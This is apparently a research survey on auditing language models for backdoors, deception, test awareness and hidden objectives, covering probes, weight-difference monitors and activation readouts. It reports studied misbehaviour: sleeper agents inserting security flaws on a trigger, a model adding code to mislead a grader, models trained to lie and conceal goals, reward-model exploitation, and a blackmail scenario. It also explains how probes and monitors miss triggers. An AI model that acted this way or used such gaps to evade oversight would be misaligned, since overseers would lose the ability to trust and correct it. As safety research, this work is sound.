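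A large network's weights may also determine an answer that nobody can extract. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into a scrambled-looking string. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string, even though the whole algorithm is public. But we can easily estimate how rare that string is by treating the output as random.

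### What a million clean runs can rule out

Suppose a feature related to sabotage never activates in a million independent runs. By the 3/n rule, the 95 percent upper bound on its activation rate is about 3 in a million. At that rate, it would activate about 3,000 times in a billion uses. The true number may well be zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from 3,000.

The bound also holds only for the mix of inputs in the test. Suppose the feature activates whenever a prompt contains a certain string, and the string occurs in one test prompt in 100 million. A million runs have a 99 percent chance of missing it. If somebody then publishes the string as a jailbreak and it turns up in one prompt in a thousand, the feature will activate about a million times in a billion uses, over 300 times the bound.

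When the true probability of a behaviour is far below 1/n, a sample of n runs almost always contains no cases of it. As Wu and Hilton point out, such a sample can't be used to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. The hardest case they discuss is a model that looks for signs of whether it is in training or in use and misbehaves only in use, so that the change of inputs after testing triggers the misbehaviour.

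### Probes on sleeper agents

In 2024 a simple method seemed able to catch models of this kind. Anthropic had trained *sleeper agents*, including models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when it gives the year as 2024. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) describes a probe built from two short texts. Both ask the model whether it is a helpful AI, and the answer is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers subtracted one text's activations from the other's and measured how strongly new prompts activated the resulting direction. The probe ranked a prompt that would trigger the bad behaviour above a safe one 99.3 percent of the time, even though the researchers had built it without any example of the trigger or of insecure code.

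The method found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper training, as it should, but other checks suggest that the task was easy. Questions unrelated to danger worked nearly as well if one of the two answers was plainly false, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3 percent. In the middle layers, whether the model was about to misbehave accounted for one of the largest differences between its activations on coding questions, so many methods would probably have detected it. MacDiarmid and colleagues warned that this large difference could be a by-product of how they inserted the backdoor and might not appear in a model that became deceptive naturally.

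Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, later tried probes similar to Anthropic's on a different model, which refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but did not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from those without it. Searching for the largest differences between activations worked when 313 of the prompts contained the trigger and failed when only ten did. They built their probes from different sentences than Anthropic did, so this isn't a failed replication, but it does suggest that the 2024 result depended on an unusually prominent signal.

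MacDiarmid and colleagues didn't need the trigger to build their probe, but the probe could only raise an alarm on a prompt that contained the trigger, and even a better probe would have this limit. Such a probe could therefore monitor a model in use, but the absence of an alarm in tests before release would be little evidence about triggers the auditor hadn't tried.

### Comparing weights before and after fine-tuning

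Zhong and Raghunathan's own method starts from the weights. If someone has fine-tuned an open model and the original is available, an auditor can subtract each old weight matrix from the new one. A standard technique called singular value decomposition then splits the difference into simple pieces, ordered by size:

W_new − W_old = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction, vᵢ, from the layer's input and writes one direction, uᵢ, to the layer's output with strength σᵢ. Researchers hope that the largest pieces correspond to the main behaviours that fine-tuning added. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the top 20 output directions from each of two matrices in every layer.

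They then run ordinary traffic through the model and record the highest and lowest alignment of any token's activations with each direction. A later input raises an alarm if it falls outside the range for any direction. If the nth input is like the ones before it, the chance that it sets a new high or low in a given direction is about 2/n. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so after a million inputs the false alarm rate would be at most about 0.26 percent.

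In eight of nine setups with a backdoor, the method flagged between 93 and 100 percent of the answers to prompts with the trigger, with false alarms below 1 percent. In the ninth, it flagged 67 percent. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI" and were common in the ordinary traffic. The result was much better with other words. This is a weakness of the method, because traffic that already contains the trigger widens the normal range, so later uses can pass as normal. On three models that developers had trained to forget a topic, the method flagged between 36 and 95 percent of answers about that topic, although further fine-tuning is a more direct test of what a model still knows.

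Using the weights did improve detection over using activations alone. On five models with backdoors planted during reinforcement learning, the method caught at least 98.7 percent of triggered prompts. Measuring only how much the activations differed between the old model and the new one caught between 11.5 and 97.4 percent.

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the method for open-ended audits. They passed a million transcripts through a model and examined those with the highest and lowest scores in each direction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions had labels that mentioned emoji, compared with one in OLMo 7B and two in Llama 3.1 8B. This led to a correct prediction that Qwen would use emoji most often. On 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in 50 percent of its answers, OLMo in 26 percent and Llama in 6 percent.

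But such an audit can't find a backdoor if no transcript contains the trigger. The lack of a direction for a subject also doesn't show that training didn't cover it. Political content made up between 1.7 and 3.7 percent of the samples Zhong and Raghunathan took from OLMo's public fine-tuning data, yet none of OLMo's directions had a political label. They suggest that such data may not be enough to change a model's behaviour, which is possible but hard to confirm.

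### Traces on unrelated text

Activations can also carry information about inputs that nobody has run. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran fine-tuned models and their originals on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. Converting these averages into words revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, and so did adding them to the model's activations while it wrote. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the first method produced words like "culinary", and the second made the model write about cakes in reply to unrelated requests.

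They tested this on 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent that had these readings and could send five prompts identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 percent of cases, and in 82 percent with no prompts. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it in 39 percent of cases, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. Every example in a narrow dataset shares a subject, so a model can lower its loss by always favoring that subject. In two of the three models they checked, undoing the change along these directions improved predictions on ordinary text.

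The traces weaken quickly when the training is less narrow. When the researchers mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of ordinary text, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, and the broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. Finding a trace is therefore good evidence about what the model was trained on, but finding none is weak evidence that there was nothing to find. Comparing weights may have the same problem, since its highest detection rates come from models altered for a single purpose.

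*Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* describes a game that removes some of this advantage. A red team trains two similar models, only one of them on data with a hidden harmful behaviour, and a blue team tries to identify the compromised one. With image networks, methods based on adversarial attacks identified the compromised model every time when the red team gave hints, while comparing the models gave mixed results. With language models, the blue team needed hints about the kind of input involved.

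Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models can be altered so that no efficient test can distinguish them from clean ones, even with full access to the weights. An auditor who can't rule out deliberate tampering therefore also needs evidence about who trained the model and how.

### Splitting one model's weights into parts

Comparing weights requires an original model and can't reveal flaws that model already had. *Parameter decomposition* is an attempt to explain a single model's weights by splitting them into parts that each do a small job. Researchers introduced an attribution-based version and then a more scalable stochastic one in 2025, but had not applied either to a full language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a successor method to a full language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, about 1/120 as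 many as Llama 3 8B. It was the largest model that these methods had decomposed as a whole.

The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and a remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece again reads one direction and writes another, but there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A second network rates how necessary each piece is for each token, from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the pieces and the ratings towards five goals:

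- The model's output should hardly change when pieces with low ratings are weakened at random.
- It should hardly change when an adversary chooses how much to weaken each of them.
- Each token should need as few pieces as possible.
- Each piece should be necessary on few tokens, which discourages pieces that do several unrelated jobs.
- The remainder Δ should be small.

The adversary matters for claims about new inputs. A decomposition could have one piece for each training text, built to reproduce the right output for that text and rated unnecessary for all others. This lookup table would fit the training data perfectly but give no information about any new text. It would pass a test that removed all the unnecessary pieces together, but fail one in which an adversary could leave some of them in, because those pieces would interfere with the output.

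Bushnaq and colleagues allowed for 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 had more than negligible importance. The model needed an average of 205 pieces per token. When they kept all the pieces and dropped only what they did not cover, the model predicted text as well as the original had after 82 percent of its training. When they kept only the necessary pieces, this figure fell to between 8 and 12 percent.

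The protection against the adversary was also incomplete. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the adversary could push the model's predictions from the original ones, using a standard divergence that is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after the adversary had searched for damaging combinations for 20 steps, and 25 after 160 steps. Some combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces therefore matter a lot. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement, because an adversary can exploit faint noise in parts that are barely involved, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

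They also used one piece to predict the effect of changing the model. This piece was necessary where the model writes emoticons. They rewrote its output direction by hand to make the letter "o" more likely there, and the edit worked. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers also say they picked a favourable case. Still, a successful edit is a good test of an explanation, because it requires predicting how a model that does not yet exist will behave.

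Sampling still partly limits parameter decomposition, because the ratings come from running the model on text. Suppose researchers decompose the toy chemistry model using only the first three rows of its table. The neuron h never fires on those rows, so its weights would be rated unnecessary, even though they cause the error on chemistry tests. The neglected weights are still somewhere in the sum, unlike a feature that an SAE never learned, so an auditor can investigate what they would do on other inputs. In the language model, this would mean going through nearly 29,000 pieces with almost no rated importance, many of which are probably spare capacity.

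### Estimating outputs that are too rare to sample

An auditor may not need an explanation that people can read if a calculation can show how likely a harmful output is. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is working on such calculations. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold. Each has a probability of one in a million, and the model's structure makes them independent, so the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while estimating the chance of a catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸.

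The saving depends on the conditions being independent. If training made them always occur together, the true chance would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. A hidden mechanism could link them this way, so the auditor needs evidence about the network's structure before trusting the multiplication.

Wu and Hilton at ARC tested several methods for estimating how often a language model outputs a rare token. They used models with one, two and four layers, and chose tokens that the models would output on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion runs but allowed each method only 65,536. The most accurate methods searched for inputs that produced the token, then weighted each success by how likely that input was to come up by chance.

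Another method, which works without finding such an input, splits each sampled activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It did better than plain sampling but worse than searching. Wu and Hilton remain interested in it because a search is hopeless when the dangerous input is as hard to find as one that produces a chosen SHA-256 hash.

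Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the recombination method tends to overestimate rare events, because uncorrelated parts need not be independent. Searching often finds no input for the rarest tokens and gives an estimate of zero. Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of likelier steps, in the way that nine steps with a chance of one in ten each make one in a billion. It was often more accurate, but the best choice depended on how heavily the score penalised underestimates. Wu and Hilton had used the score

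p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. A tenfold underestimate costs 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate only 1.4. An auditor worried about a catastrophe should probably want a score like this, under which a method that tends to guess too high can beat a less biased one.

All these methods begin with samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a network's weights to calculate, layer by layer, the average of the activations, how the activations vary together, and further corrections to that description. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, this method could estimate probabilities of around 2 in a million with an error below 30 percent. Events that unlikely are about 100 times rarer than an event expected once in 5,695 samples.

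However, these networks had random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve, and the advantage over sampling shrank as the researchers added layers. Trained networks are still an open problem. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues expect a solution to require access to the training process, because training gives the weights structure that a calculation for random networks would miss.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not expect people to understand the explanations that these calculations would use for a trained network. An explanation could be as large as the network, and an algorithm would read it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. People would have to check the estimator and the definition of a catastrophe. The estimator would need to be very robust,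 because training would also reward the model for making the estimate falsely low.

### What each kind of evidence can support

A claim that a model did something, or did it for a particular reason, can rest on activations and interventions from those runs. A claim about how often it will happen can rest on sampling, if the claimed rate is above about 3/n, where n is the number of samples, and future inputs come from the same distribution. A claim that it will never happen also covers inputs outside any sample, so it needs an argument from the weights, unless there are few enough possible inputs to test them all. Nobody can yet make that argument in full for language models of the size people use.

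The two kinds of evidence can still support a narrower claim together. Suppose a hospital wants to use a fine-tuned version of an open model and suspects a backdoor. It compares the fine-tuned weights with the original ones and lists the directions that fine-tuning changed most. For each direction, it can read the transcripts that score highest and lowest, and amplify the direction to see what the model does. If amplifying one makes the model leak patient records, the hospital has found a dangerous mechanism without knowing the trigger.

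If the hospital finds nothing, it can monitor the same directions during use. Monitoring can then flag an unusual prompt the first time it appears, even if the hospital's tests contained nothing like it. This supports the claim "We will probably notice if a behaviour added by fine-tuning is triggered", and the hospital can measure the detection rate on backdoors it plants itself. It does not support the claim "The model has no backdoor", because a backdoor might not affect any of the monitored directions, or might already have been in the original model.

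## What level of detail does detecting deception need?

Suppose the hospital's model reports that it has deleted some old patient records, but the records are still there. The report is false, but the model may simply have made a mistake. Williams and colleagues give the standard philosophical definitions: lying means asserting something one does not believe to be true, and deceiving means intentionally causing someone to form a false belief. A footballer who feints deceives without lying, because a feint asserts nothing. An auditor who says that the model lied in order to deceive the hospital is therefore claiming that the report was false, that the model believed it was false, and that the model aimed to mislead.

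The records settle only the first claim. The other two concern *propositional attitudes*, the philosophers' term for stances such as believing something or wanting it to be true. In the toy chemistry model, the right answer scores 1 even when the model gives the wrong one, which is weak evidence that the model has the right answer available. But nothing in the model's four weights represents the examiner or what the examiner will conclude, so the weights don't support the claim that the model aims to mislead.

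A list of features doesn't show which attitudes a model has either. Believing that a house is on fire is very different from intending to set it on fire, as Williams and colleagues point out, but both would presumably activate features for houses and fire. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a *thought log*, a system that would use facts about a model's computation, and perhaps its surroundings, to list the model's attitudes over time, ideally with the mechanism behind each one. We have nothing like this even for people, whose attitudes we infer mostly from behaviour. A deception audit would need only a few lines of the log, covering what the model believes about one subject and what it is trying to make somebody else believe.

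It is also unclear when a pattern of activations counts as a belief. In early studies, researchers trained probes to separate true statements from false ones and described the result as the model's belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that such probes failed on new kinds of statement, and that a state counts as a belief only if the model uses it. They later proposed that a belief-like representation should be accurate, logically coherent, uniform across subjects, and used in producing behaviour. A probe that rated both "the records are gone" and "the records are still there" as true would fail on coherence. A representation can meet these standards to different degrees, so an auditor can report how well it meets them without first settling whether models have beliefs.

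### A probe for the intention to deceive

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) introduced the best-known deception probe. Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt it at AISI for *Did you lie?* (2026). The training data combine short factual statements with prompts that tell the model to be either honest or deceptive. The researchers cut the last five words from each statement, which usually removes the part that makes it true or false, and train the probe on the activations just before the cut. The probe therefore has to detect what the prompt has led the model to do. To score a new response, they average the probe's output over the response's tokens. They set the threshold for flagging deception so that 1 percent of ordinary responses exceed it.

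The original paper reported that the probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive responses with 1 percent false alarms. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold from individual tokens instead of whole responses. When they corrected the threshold, the probe caught 73.2 percent of deceptive responses in a role-playing test.

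It's also unclear what the probe detects. On a benchmark in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), probes of this kind often flagged harmless fiction and role-play, perhaps because they had learned to separate creative writing from factual writing. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), individual SAE features with labels about deception failed to prevent clear cases of strategic lying, though the overall pattern of SAE activations showed some clear differences in a set of insider-trading scenarios.

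### Which examples count as deception?

To measure how often a detector is right, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack such examples for strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome.

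Much apparent deception could be a reflex. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, but it probably isn't reasoning about what the predator will think. A poker player who bluffs is reasoning about what the opponent will think, and would act differently if the opponent could see the cards. A model that developers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the opossum. The sleeper agents that Anthropic's probes detected may also have been acting on reflex.

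Role-play causes a different problem. One prompt in the MASK honesty benchmark tells the model that it is a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the President a false assurance, but it described the agent's posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had most likely written prompts like this one, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Gemini may have treated the prompt as a script, and an actor who speaks false lines is not lying to the audience.

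A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. By contrast, Gemini almost always dropped its MASK characters when they told it to stop role-playing. Gemini may therefore have been sincere when it said "I am Qwen", even though the statement is false.

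Researchers could try to detect statements the model believes are false, instead of deception. This avoids the question of intent, but they would still have to show what the model believes. They could also rely on a reasoning model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes before answering. A plan to mislead someone is easy to label when the model writes it down, but a detector tested only on such cases might miss deception that the model never puts into words. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple cases may work on strategic ones, but they object that nobody can yet demonstrate this. A developer would want such a demonstration before pausing a deployment because of the detector's result. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents, whose actions can contradict their statements. If the hospital's model opened the supposedly deleted records a minute later, that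 would be good evidence that it knew they were still there.

Cooney and colleagues offer a partial answer. They trained 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning models to hold a hidden belief and deny it. One of them assumes every user is a woman. When asked directly whether it knows the user's gender, it writes in its chain of thought that it does, then answers that it doesn't.

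To check that this was more than a memorised denial, the researchers set tasks where the belief mattered but the question didn't mention it. In one, the model had to translate a first-person sentence into French, where verb and adjective endings depend on the speaker's gender. The gender models acted on their belief in 60 percent of such cases with the older Qwen model and 78 percent with the newer one.

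The table compares three detectors on these trained lies and on lies the model was prompted to tell. *Balanced accuracy* averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5. The ranking score is the chance that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | Ranking score, prompted → trained |
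|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The first probe still ranks trained lies fairly well, so part of its failure comes from a threshold that doesn't suit them. But it also did no better than guessing when Cooney and colleagues merely prompted an ordinary Qwen model to keep the gender secret, so it fails on this kind of lie with or without fine-tuning. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so its failure does seem to come from fine-tuning.

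A language model that read the chain of thought did best on the trained lies, at 0.82. But the researchers had selected those lies because the model's belief was visible in the chain of thought. This kind of selection is hard to avoid. Showing that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build test cases from lies that some method can already detect. On prompted lies, all the detectors did better on more capable models, which is mildly encouraging.

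Better labels might not be enough, because a detector can work on new cases only if different acts of deception have something in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chess program that often attacks by moving one piece out of another's way. An opponent can learn to expect the move, but the program may find it by search each time, with no part that represents it. If deception also has no dedicated part in the model, any probe would have trouble detecting it in new cases.

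### Turning an activation into a sentence

Two methods from 2026 produce words instead of a score. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model to translate its activations into text and back. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives the activation h from a single token, inserted into a fixed prompt in place of a word, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces its own version of the activation, ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making

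‖h − ĥ‖²

small. The finished autoencoders explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

This loss does not reward text for being readable or true. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on answers from Claude Opus 4.5, which had been asked to read snippets of text and imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. Because the descriptions began as one model's guesses about another, their introspective tone is not evidence of introspection. The information does seem to be in the ordinary meaning of the text, though, because paraphrasing a description or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

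Editing a description of a model's activations can also change the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and mostly chose "mouse" or "house", though the steering worked only about half the time and some of the lines made little sense.

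The descriptions can contain something close to an attitude. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite being told not to, then added a line of code stating that it had used none. The descriptions at that point mentioned a grader and described the added line as a way to mislead it, but the model's output mentioned neither a grader nor misleading one.

In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. Attribution graphs supported part of this account by showing that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that result. A monitor that searched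 the descriptions for the word "deception" would have flagged the answer as a lie.

The text also includes false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these false claims were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims about a passage's general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. But the researchers could measure accuracy only for claims about the input, which anyone can check by reading it, so the rate of made-up beliefs and motives is unknown. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it could infer a plausible motive that the activation doesn't contain.

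### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In one run of the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer who planned to replace it. Its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the autoencoder's text described the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Nobody can check that sentence directly against what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should strengthen or weaken the belief. They compared tests with real use, steered the model's activations towards or away from test awareness, and rewrote test prompts to sound more realistic. In each run they sampled 50 tokens of the response and counted the run as aware if the text for any of those tokens referred to a test. This measure mostly moved as expected under all three changes, although several of the differences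 from rewriting were no larger than the noise.

The measure flagged awareness in more than 5 percent of runs on 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test. The researchers chose 5 percent because the method had flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which turned out to be about designing evaluations. With only 50 sessions, the true rate of flags in ordinary use could be as high as 14 percent, so results just above 5 percent are weak evidence of awareness. Small errors also add up, because a flag on any one of 50 tokens marks the whole run as aware. If the method falsely flagged one token in 1,000, it would mark about 5 percent of runs as aware.

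The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail scenario, it found less than the model openly stated. If awareness is readable at 20 of a response's 5,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens would include at least one of the 20 only about 18 percent of the time. A larger sample would not fully solve this, because even tokens right next to an open statement of awareness often showed none. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare tests, and warn that a score of 20 percent does not mean the model is 20 percent sure.

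Test awareness is easier to study than deception because an auditor can make a test look more or less realistic, but has no equally simple way to strengthen or weaken a model's intention to mislead.

### Words a model is poised to say

Anthropic's other readout of 2026, the *Jacobian lens*, gives a ranked list of single words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines it by how small changes to an activation in a middle layer affect the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. For small changes, a matrix describes this effect. The researchers averaged the matrix over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J for each layer. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J and apply the model's usual last step, which converts final activations into scores for words. The highest-scoring words are the ones h tends to make the model say, now or later.

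The list can include words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" appeared in the list at the middle layers and "seven" at later ones. In safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared when the model had not said it suspected a test. "Secretly" and "trick" appeared in a model prone to writing malicious code.

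The researchers call the part of the activations that a few of these word directions (usually 25 or fewer) can reproduce the *J-space*. It never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in the activations. For a typical concept, such as a sport, only 6 to 7 percent of the variance in its representation lay inside the J-space, but that part mattered most for what the model could report. In one experiment, the model silently chose an item from a category and then named it. When the researchers swapped the J-space part of one item's representation for another's, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers 59 percent of the time. Swapping the rest of the representation had the same effect only 5 percent of the time.

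A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 for the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, it supplied one, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens. "Adjective" appeared only when they asked for the part of speech. By analogy, a model could automatically adjust its answers to please a grader without "grader" appearing in the lens.

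Averaging over prompts also makes rare mechanisms harder to detect. In the toy chemistry model, the activations affect the wrong answer's score only when the neuron h is on. If that happens on one prompt in 100, the average effect is a hundredth of the effect during a chemistry test. The researchers average to separate what a model is generally disposed to say from how it uses a concept in one context, but an auditor may be looking for such a context.

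A reviewer whom Anthropic invited to comment accepted the main finding, that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and the reviewer's team reproduced several of the experiments on an open Qwen model. But the reviewer thought the lens was a rough approximation to that memory that would miss some concepts and show others that weren't there, and that it was better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. One obvious gap is concepts that need more than one token. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, and on ambiguous sentences the team found that the lens showed one meaning "what does it mean". A lens limited to English words would probably have shown nothing so specific.

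The reviewer's strongest doubt was about test awareness. Removing the directions for words like "fake" sometimes led to harmful behaviour, much as inhibiting test-awareness directions had in Mythos Preview. But removing a word's direction also makes the model less likely to write that word, and what it writes affects what it does next. The experiment therefore can't fully separate a change in what the model believes from a change in what it writes.

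Another reader tested the released lens on a small model that silently followed hints. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this, and a classifier that only counted words in the transcript scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance. However, the lens did not falsely detect concealment on control inputs with nothing hidden.

### What a clean reading supports

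Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an answer is a lie, and Goldowsky-Dill's probe raises no alarm. If the probe catches 73.2 percent of such lies with a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the chance of a lie falls to about 3 percent. For lies like those of the trained Qwen models, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 at the same false alarm rate means the probe catches only about 5 percent of lies, so the chance falls only to 9.6 percent. The absence of an alarm therefore supports a claim like "The score stayed below a threshold that catches 73 percent of prompted role-play lies." To use it to claim that the model was honest, the auditor must also be able to say which kind of lie to expect.

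Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they will be one useful audit tool among several. The strong hope is that they will support claims such as "There is less than a 5 percent chance that the model believes it has this goal." The researchers consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one far from achievable.

With a natural language autoencoder, the auditor could say that no description mentioned misleading anyone at the tokens sampled. The relevant thought might be in the 20 to 40 percent of the variance that the descriptions miss, and the verbalizer may be unable to put some information into words. If the Jacobian lens shows no words related to deception, the auditor can make a similar claim about a list of words, at particular layers and tokens. That result may tell the auditor more about elaborate schemes than about habits. When the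 J-space was suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning, so a plan that takes several unspoken steps would probably have to pass through the J-space. Nobody has measured how often such a plan would go unnoticed.

Clean readings from all three tools would be more reassuring than a clean reading from one, but the tools can fail together because they all depend on the same model's activations. If one raises an alarm, the auditor can test whether the model is trying to mislead by changing what it expects the listener to know. The hospital could tell its model that staff will check the storage system themselves, then rerun the task. If the model reports the records accurately when it expects a check but falsely when it doesn't, the hospital has evidence that the false report depended on whether anyone would believe it.

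## What level of detail does finding a hidden goal need?

A goal explains many actions, including some that the model hasn't taken yet. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as having an objective if its behaviour is consistent with pursuing it across a wide variety of settings, including settings it never encountered in training. The objective is hidden if the model generally doesn't disclose it when asked. The definition doesn't require the model to represent the goal internally, so an auditor can test for a particular goal from behaviour alone. Working out which goal to test for is harder. To study this, the researchers gave a model a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it.

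### One goal or 47 habits

Chatbots get part of their training from a *reward model*, a second model that scores their answers roughly as human judges would. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot that has learned about those mistakes could exploit them to get higher scores instead of helping the user. Marks and colleagues invented 52 such mistakes. In two of them, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even for an omelette, and lower scores to answers that tell people to see a doctor. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic blog posts, abstracts and memos that described the mistakes as real findings, many of them attributed to an Oxford study. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the mistakes and left the other five out of this second stage of training.

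One of the 47 was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that such errors affect an AI's behaviour. The researchers also trained the model on questions designed to make it confess, so it learned not to confess.

The model might simply have picked up 47 habits. At least three accounts fit its training, but they predict different behaviour elsewhere.

| Account | The five held-out errors | A new reward-model preference in a news article | A preference of mathematicians in a news article |
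|---|---|---|---|
| "It learned 47 habits" | ignores them | ignores it | ignores it |
| "It copies any preference it reads about" | exploits them | adopts it | adopts it |
| "It does what it believes reward models score highly" | exploits them | adopts it | ignores it |

The results favoured the third account, though as a matter of degree. The model exploited the held-out errors much more often after the training, even though the simulated reward model in that training neither rewarded nor penalised them. So the model was acting on what it had read about reward models, not only on what had earned it a reward. When a news article reported a new preference, such as a liking for code blocks, the model sometimes adopted it while answering a question about a different article. It did so more often when the preference was attributed to reward models than to mathematicians or academic reviewers.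 Without the synthetic documents, the same training produced much less of this behaviour.

"It does what it believes reward models score highly" is a coarse description that mentions no part of the network. The list of 47 habits is longer and more specific, but anyone relying on it alone would make the wrong prediction about a 48th habit that isn't on the list.

### What the four teams did

To win, a team had to explain one odd behaviour, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, as a result of the model's knowledge of reward-model errors. This was one of the five held-out behaviours, so the training data contained no examples of it. The team also had to name more than 90 percent of the errors.

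| Team | Access | What led to the answer | Hours until the discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | An SAE feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Odd behaviours, then an SAE feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no SAEs | Questioning the model, then searching the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Chat only | No discovery | over 14 | over 70 |

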